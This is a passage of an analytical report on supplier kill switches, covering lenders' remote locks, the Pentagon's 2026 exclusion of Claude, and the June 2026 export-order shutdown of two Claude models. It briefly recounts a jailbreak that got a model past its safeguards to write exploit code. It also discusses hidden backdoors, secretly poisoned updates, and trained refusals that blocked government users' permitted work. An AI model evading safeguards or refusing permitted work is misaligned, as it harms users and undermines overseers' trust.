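A borrower who pays every day finishes on day 107 and never loses power. One who can pay only every other day has the use of the money for longer, but spends half the nights without power and may lose the chance of another loan. The median household with a secured loan had no power on 50 of the first 200 days, though without the lock it could have missed the same payments and kept its power.

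### Objections to lenders' locks

Those 50 days are the scheme's main drawback, and they are hardest on people whose income has stopped. Sun-Connect's *Remote Lockouts* describes a borrower called Harima who felt ashamed on the nights her system was locked, although she had understood the terms and her supplier had given her a few extra days. Gertler and colleagues point out that a temporary lock is much gentler than taking the system away, but the comparison matters less in Uganda, where Fenix physically repossessed fewer than 5 percent of the systems on defaulted loans.

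Small instalments can also hide a high price. A Fenix borrower who made each daily payment of less than a dollar on time was paying interest at an annual rate of 119 percent. Small loans from other Ugandan lenders averaged about 73 percent a few years earlier. Few borrowers could work out the rate from the daily payment, particularly since the deposit did not count towards the 300,000 they owed.

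Lenders have extended remote locks to phones. PayJoy, a San Francisco company, has sold lockable phones on credit since 2016 and operates on a large scale in Mexico. Two of India's largest consumer lenders also use such locks. Locking a phone does more harm than shutting off a solar lamp if the borrower needs the phone to find work, call a doctor or send the overdue payment. California requires anti-theft locks to leave emergency calls working, but that rule was not written for lenders' locks.

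GOGLA, the trade association for off-grid solar companies, has a consumer protection code that covers some of these complaints. It calls for clear prices and terms, responsible selling, good service, protection of personal data and fair treatment. The code is voluntary, so a customer with a dishonest supplier still depends on national law.

### Why people put up with these locks

The Ugandan trial gives an unusually direct measure of resistance because the researchers offered the same loan with and without a lock. Among the households that Fenix reached, 51 percent of those offered the loan without a lock took it, compared with 44 percent of those offered it with one. The lock put off about one in seven of those who would otherwise have borrowed. Households that valued their electricity most were the most likely to be deterred, which suggests that people understood what they were risking.

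Those who accepted received money they could not easily have borrowed elsewhere, and could end a lock with a single payment. They had also already paid off a system that Fenix could lock, and had seen whether Fenix restored the power as promised. First-time buyers lack that experience, so more of them might refuse.

No comparable trial exists for phones, but the owner of an iPhone has less to fear from the lock than a borrower does. The lock protects the owner's property and does nothing while the phone is in normal use. A buyer who distrusts it can turn it off and keep the phone, and California made turning it off a legal right.

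## The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted freedom from the limits on Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic refused to drop two of those limits. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, partly out of concern that it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The US government was the buyer in this case and feared the supplier itself, whereas foreign buyers often fear that the US government will order an American supplier to cut them off.

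### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and got their own version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system would choose a target and fire without a human decision. The Pentagon had not treated these limits as a danger, and its security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting.

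In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

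Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat was a form of state compulsion, although governments usually compel suppliers for foreign policy reasons rather than as customers.

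Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies that relied on them, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. After the formal determination of 3 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

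### The fear of interference during operations

The government's reasoning comes from a four-page memo dated 2 March, written by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the Pentagon had crossed its red lines. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors, and of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

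Michael later described two incidents behind his concern. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, in a remark to a software vendor. In December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander would have good reason to dislike it during an attack. The first incident is weaker evidence, because Anthropic took no action to stop the operation and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

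### Anthropic's account

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. They said that the company hands over a copy of the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and after that cannot reach the model, see what users type, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a program that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot intervene.

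A deployed model does not drift, because its behaviour depends on numbers that training has already fixed. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon has to install it in place of the old one. Before the switch, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test the new model with prompts that resemble real work. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

This was a better answer than Nvidia gave Beijing or the Pentagon gave its F-35 customers, because the buyer, in this case the Pentagon, ran the systems in question and could check the answer. The government offered no evidence against it. On 17 March Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time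 access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a new model that it had secretly "poisoned".

### Two laws and two rulings

As Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, Hegseth had relied on two separate laws. Challenges to them go to different courts, and Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March.

The older law, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it. On 26 March, Lin suspended the designation under this law and the wider bans, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly over a contract. Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law and the Pentagon's rules require. He never explained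 which milder measures he had considered, and he relied on Michael for a risk assessment that should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers had already contacted the company, worried about the consequences of working with it.

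The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data ..." a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Challenges go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, where three judges declined in April to suspend the exclusion. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

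The same judges upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the law covers only people with hostile intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes his reasoning that to "manipulate" could simply mean to control something skilfully, and to "deny" could mean to decline to allow something. The Pentagon could therefore act on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does it.

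Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that the majority's reading treats a contractor as certain to engage in manipulation once it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern. So does Frazier (2026), who objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe different threats.

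In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", which supports the majority. But "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and readers normally expect the last item in such a list to be the same kind of thing as the others, which supports the other side.

The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the difference in wording cannot explain. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints his reasoning that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject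 in January 2026, and acted only when he rejected the contract term.

The courts may have disagreed partly because Lin was also reviewing Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings. Those measures look much more like punishment than a decision about the Pentagon's own computers does. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but reject the wider bans.

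On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

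### Refusals that need no switch

Katsas based his conclusion on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, without relying on a remote kill switch. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also cited the dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

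A built-in refusal is a trained limit on what a model will do, and it works without contact with the developer. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written "constitution", a set of principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it tends to respond as intended, and every copy then has the same tendency. An owner can protect a solar inverter from remote commands by disconnecting it from the internet, but disconnecting a computer that runs Claude would not remove the model's refusals.

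The software locks in Newag's trains also worked without an outside command, but researchers could find them by decompiling the program and reading the conditions that triggered them. Claude's tendency to refuse is spread across a vast set of numbers and depends on how the model interprets each request, so nobody can read a list of everything it will refuse, and the buyer has to test it.

Suppose the Pentagon tries 10,000 realistic prompts and Claude refuses none. If the true refusal rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

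(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percent. The Pentagon could therefore be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. But if its staff then sent a million prompts, up to about 300 refusals would still be consistent with the test. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones, and a war may produce requests that no tester imagined. A refusal that a supplier had deliberately hidden behind a rare trigger would be harder still to find.

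The court record shows less of this problem than the majority's summary implies. Lin describes only one incident, in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem when it found out, though the agency did need its supplier's help to get its work done. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, where Lin found that the ban on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

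A contractual limit depends on people to enforce it. Anthropic could not have seen a breach, and Claude might well have carried out the forbidden task. But the contractors that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had also agreed to the terms, and a contractor that fears a lawsuit may tell the military to stop. Anthropic could also have refused to provide its next model. The old copies would have kept working, much like an F-35 without upgrades, but AI models become outdated far faster than aircraft.

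Even if Anthropic showed that it had no kill switch, the Pentagon could therefore still worry that Claude would not follow instructions. At the May hearing, Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this argument applies to every large AI model. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was technically no riskier than the others, so its only remaining reason for treating Claude differently was its distrust of Anthropic.

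### Whether the fear was a pretext

The order of events counts against the government. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael wrote the analysis supporting it the following Monday. Lin found no earlier document in which the Pentagon had identified a supply-chain risk from Anthropic. Michael also argued in his memo that the danger grew as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

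Officials also behaved as though they wanted more of Claude. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use, would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. News reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. That agency belongs to the Defense Department, the same department that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. (Relations were not uniformly warm, since an export order in June forced the company to withdraw two models.)

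Some of this conduct has an innocent explanation. If the danger lay in Anthropic's contract terms, better terms would have reduced it, so Michael had a reason to keep negotiating. A model that refuses to look for a software flaw also does less immediate harm than one that fails during an attack. Even the six-month phase-out makes sense if the Pentagon feared poisoned updates, because the copies already installed could not change, but it makes little sense if Michael expected Anthropic to shut Claude off during an operation.

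The ultimatum is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. A company that planned to tamper with its models could sign an "all lawful uses" clause and tamper with them anyway, yet Hegseth offered to drop the matter if Anthropic signed. He gave a simpler motive in his announcement, where he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. There is strong evidence that the Pentagon objected to any such veto, but only weak evidence that it expected sabotage.

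Objecting to a supplier's terms is reason enough to buy from someone else, and Lin said the Pentagon was free to do so. But such an objection does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

### What rival suppliers accepted

Anthropic's competitors agreed to the "all lawful use" standard that it had rejected, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff that later leaked, though he had an interest in belittling a rival's deal. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

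When these companies accepted the standard, they gave up the right to object to a lawful use under the contract. Their models may still refuse some lawful uses because of how they were trained, so the Pentagon has to test its new suppliers' systems for the same problem.

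## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude models and Europe's response

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Claude, partly on the grounds that Anthropic might switch the model off. In June another US department forced Anthropic to switch off two Claude models for customers worldwide. This was a developer shutdown, in which an AI developer ends or suspends a model that customers are using.

### From a jailbreak report to a worldwide shutdown

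The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying system with different safeguards. Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts.

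Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

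The letter told Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all users, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French engineer working in Boston, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

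Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of them. This limited the damage. Fable had been out for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and most could return to the model they had used at the start of the week. Organisations that used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems had no equal substitute, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing it had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

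### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send one without first publishing a general rule, and a company that then exports without a licence risks prosecution. Such letters usually concern sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, and the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

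The order was also legally doubtful. Claude customers send text to computers that Anthropic controls and receive text back, but they never receive the model. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department took the view that remote access to software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

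None of this helped customers on the night of 12 June. Anthropic obeyed the order at once, so doubts about its validity did not delay the shutdown.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It gave no details of the evidence. Mayer Brown thinks the models' known hacking abilities gave the fear some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for responding with a licence requirement that covers every foreigner.

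Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing special. When it gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

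In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. But it argued that this order met none of those conditions, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

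Some observers blamed Anthropic, which had called Mythos too dangerous for wide release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. That explains why officials were alarmed about Mythos, but not why they restricted Fable over abilities that foreigners could get from Kimi.

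### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, in a letter obtained by the Washington Examiner (*US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). Anthropic described these partners as a set of American organisations. Fable stayed off. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day, though customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

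Anthropic changed Fable before it returned, and customers had no say in the changes. The company had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Within days, some users were complaining about restricted coding and censored answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

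The settlement was also conditional. In his letter, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releasing future models. He kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), which is unlikely to reassure foreign buyers.

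The partial return of Mythos lasted only four days, but it matters to foreign buyers. Washington has more reason to avoid a shutdown that also hits American customers, which gives foreigners some protection. A list of approved American users removes that protection. A reliable nationality check would also remove it, and Anthropic might want to build one so that another order would not cut off its American customers.

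### The court and the refinery

Europeans had reason to worry about American suppliers before June 2026. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it was in contact with the court during the process that led to Khan's disconnection, but said it did not "cease or suspend its services to the ICC" at any point. It later told the British Parliament that the court had made the decision. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, writes that Microsoft then corrected this testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely. If those reports are right, Microsoft kept the court's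 service running only because the court disconnected Khan.

The court has gone further than most buyers in changing suppliers. Later in 2025 it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German product, as heise online reported in *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. In September 2026 it decided to stop using every information system belonging to a company under American jurisdiction, according to the Russian technology site CNews in *Больше никакой Америки* (2026).

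Using a European supplier did not solve the problem. Ten days after that report, CNews wrote that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had also given up its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions. On 9 October the United States sanctioned the whole court and gave American businesses, including technology companies, six months to end their ties with it, as Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’*. The court therefore has until about April 2027 to finish a move it began in 2025. Few buyers face anything comparable, because the United States has singled out the court and intends to stop it from working.

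In the other case of 2025, Microsoft suspended services to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy after the EU itself had sanctioned the company, mainly because of Rosneft's 49.13 percent stake. Nayara, which has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity according to S&P Global, called the suspension a dangerous precedent for corporate overreach and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued notice of the case, before any hearing, according to WorldECR (2025).

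Nayara could get its service back this way partly because the American government had not ordered the suspension. A European customer that sued over the June shutdown would have been asking an American company to defy its own government. Nayara's case also weakens any European claim to be only a victim of such power, since an Indian company has as much reason to fear a decision in Brussels as a French company has to fear one in Washington.

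### What European governments asked for

European politicians reacted to the June order within days. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said it proved that the United States "holds a real ‘kill-switch’ over essential technologies". Another member, Aura Salla, said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. The Jerusalem Post, which carried Reuters' report of the remarks, added that Asian technology executives had used the shutdown to promote their own products.

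Europe's most substantial measure is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission presented in June as part of a package on technological sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The shutdown strengthened the case for the law but cannot have caused it, because drafting such a package takes months. The act would sort cloud and AI services into four levels, from the lowest, which requires computers in the EU, to the highest, which requires control of the whole supply chain, free from interference by other countries. Government agencies would have to use the higher levels for their more sensitive work, and in some cases replace a foreign service with a European one.

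Chavez doubts that changing who owns the provider would achieve much, because a European service may still run on American chips, software or models. ProcoliX was already Dutch, which is a separate reason for doubt.

Meanwhile, European officials were trying to secure access to American AI. Leaders of the G7 group of large democracies discussed a "trusted partner" scheme that would give allies access to the most advanced models. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Its most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign, and his main request was guaranteed access to American technology. He received no guarantee, even an informal one, on chips or models, according to Reiners (2026) in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. France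 had received informal assurances that joining Pax Silica would not force the EU to copy American export controls on chips.

Viola's request is better evidence of European priorities than the speeches are, because a government that expected to replace American AI soon would not make continued access its main demand. Chavez likewise concludes from the G7 talks that, for now, allies want access to American AI on agreed terms. Reiners adds that the EU and Canada are looking at ways to bargain jointly and explore alternatives.

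These responses are all statements, proposals or requests, and none commits anyone to buying a European model. The International Criminal Court's switch to a new office software supplier goes further, but it began before the June order and concerns email and documents, so it is poor evidence of how companies that use Claude responded.

The law firms' immediate advice to those companies was to change their contracts, which they could do while still buying American AI. Spencer Fane observed that an 18-day suspension fell between a short outage, for which customers usually get a credit, and a long one, which might let them cancel. It recommended clauses providing for notice, lower fees, help with moving to another model and, eventually, a right to terminate. It also suggested that buyers require suppliers to show they can substitute another model.

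### Washington's reply

On 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats talking points disputing the idea of a government kill switch. "There is no government 'magic button,'" the cable said, arguing that pausing narrow uses of a powerful technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, was different from having a kill switch. Rubio told diplomats to present American AI as the best available and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources.

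The cable was right that officials have no shutdown button. They sent a letter, and Anthropic disabled the models. But a customer in Berlin lost access just as if officials had used such a button. The June order covered everything both models could do, from hacking to translation, rather than one narrow use. The cable did not mention Anthropic or the order.

It also promised that American companies could build independent AI infrastructure for foreign customers: "They build it. It's yours." Owning the building and the computers would protect a country from some threats but would not have kept Fable running in June, because Anthropic did not give customers a copy of the model.

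American politics soon made the message harder to deliver. Later in July, members of both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). Its sponsors wanted to keep AI under human control, not to gain leverage over Europe, but a foreign buyer would have to trust future administrations not to use the law for leverage. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sympathised with the safety concerns behind the June order, but told Reuters that the administration's use of tariffs and sanctions against friends and enemies alike made the diplomats' case difficult.

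### Open-weight models as a fallback

A buyer can avoid a shutdown by the developer by using an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run. A company that keeps a copy on its own computers needs nothing more from the developer. If a European bank had been running Kimi in its own data centre in June, neither the US nor the Chinese government could have switched it off by sending the developer a letter.

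Many of the best open-weight models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, are Chinese. Reiners says they perform about as well as American models and are much cheaper to run, and he thinks Europe may find them irresistible. The best of them are still some months behind the leading American systems, a lag that matters a great deal to a company searching for new software flaws but hardly affects one summarising insurance claims.

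The protection has limits. If the developer stops publishing new versions, the old copy works as before but gradually falls behind. If a company runs the model on rented computers, the cloud provider can still shut it off. That provider may be American, or it may be European and as nervous about sanctions as ProcoliX was. A downloaded model also keeps its built-in refusals and any hidden behaviour, as the Pentagon's copies of Claude would. Europe would be accepting these models while trying to remove Huawei's equipment from its mobile networks. The two cases differ, though, because Huawei must keep updating its radios, while the owner of a downloaded model can decline every update.

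### How much one shutdown should change a buyer's plans

Reiners argues that European fears were overblown. He sees the order as a hasty response to the reported jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so in less self-destructive ways than ordering some of America's most valuable companies to stop serving their customers. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company was preparing to go public.

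This is a good argument against expecting deliberate blackmail, but it is less reassuring to a buyer who needs the service to work. The June order was not aimed at Europe, yet it cut Europe off without warning to customers, over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor. Reiners himself wants Washington to guarantee access and says American controls on advanced models have tightened since June.

A buyer can prepare for a shutdown without leaving its American supplier. Suppose a European company would lose €200,000 for each day without a usable AI model, or €3.6 million in an 18-day suspension. If keeping an open-weight model installed and tested as a fallback costs €180,000 a year, it is worth paying for when the yearly chance of such a suspension is above 5 percent. Chavez notes that Washington had never before used export controls to withdraw a model already in use, so before June 2026 the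 company might have put the chance at 1 percent. If the shutdown raised its estimate to 10 percent, it should now pay for the fallback. Replacing its American supplier, at an extra €2 million a year, would make sense only if the chance were above 56 percent.

The actual shutdown would have cost this company far less, because Opus 4.8 stayed available. If using the older model cost it €20,000 a day, the whole suspension would have cost €360,000, and the fallback would pay for itself only if the company expected such an event at least once every two years. The case for preparing therefore depends on the risk that another order might cover all of a developer's models, or those of several developers at once.

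Governments have another reason to prepare. A company's own fallback may work well when one supplier fails, but a national cut-off would send thousands of companies looking for computing power at once, and those that had planned to rent it might find none available. No single company has much reason to pay for spare capacity on that scale, so a state that considers the risk serious would have to fund some of it.

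## How suppliers try to reassure buyers

Keeping a fallback ready costs money, and many suppliers would rather persuade buyers that they will never need one. Some open their products to inspectors, others promise to fight any order to cut a customer off, and a few give up part of their control.

### Huawei's inspection centre

In November 2010 Huawei opened a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, called the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), to examine the telecoms equipment the company sold in Britain. Huawei owned the laboratory, but the laboratory's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the list of products they examined. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked that the laboratory could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

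About 40 people worked at the laboratory. They studied Huawei's source code, tested equipment on replicas of operators' networks, and normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2018 they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), which supervised the laboratory.

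Many of the flaws were elementary, such as default passwords. The NCSC did not believe the Chinese state had caused them, but it warned that an attacker who knew about them and could reach the equipment might be able to stop a network from working properly. Careless programming could therefore give such an attacker much the same power as a kill switch.

The inspectors also had to make sure they were reading the right code. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. If Huawei had built the shipped binary from different source code, the inspection would have revealed nothing about the equipment in use. The laboratory therefore tried to rebuild products from source and compare the results with what Huawei had shipped. In 2018 it could not do this reliably, because some of Huawei's tools could produce different binaries from the same code and Huawei's build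 machines contained leftovers from earlier builds.

A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported a match for eight product builds, but each had taken special effort. Huawei had supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, which added to the work. A match proved only that the inspectors had read the right code, which was still poor. When the inspectors found critical flaws in broadband equipment in 2019, Huawei's fix introduced another major fault. Huawei fixed every vulnerability the laboratory reported during 2020, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in quality.

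American sanctions, rather than these findings, led directly to the British government's decision in the summer of 2020 to ban Huawei. The government already knew about most of the findings that January, when it still allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* describes the January decision as based on valid principles of risk management. The sanctions changed the government's mind partly because of their effect on the laboratory. The NCSC concluded that the new rules would stop Huawei from sending affected designs and binaries to Banbury, because the laboratory belonged to a company on an American trade blacklist. Huawei got around this in November by moving the laboratory into a separate company.

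Huawei had to redesign its products, possibly with untested chip-design tools. The inspectors would then have had to examine those tools as well, and the NCSC doubted that the laboratory could grow enough to do so. Even flawless code would not have saved Huawei's 5G business, because inspections in Banbury could not stop the US government from cutting off its chip supply. In 2022 the UK government made the ban legally binding on 35 operators (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

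Inspection did help Huawei in one market. Britain had only one other established supplier of fibre broadband equipment, so the NCSC planned to keep examining Huawei's for a transitional period. But it admitted it might not be able to vouch for the redesigned products.

### Kaspersky's transparency centres

Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, opened a transparency centre in Zurich in 2018 and now lists centres in 13 cities, including Madrid and Kigali. It says that customers and regulators can use the centres to review its source code, its updates and the rules it uses to detect malicious files, and to check that the code matches the public release. Kaspersky also moved some of its data processing from Russia to Switzerland.

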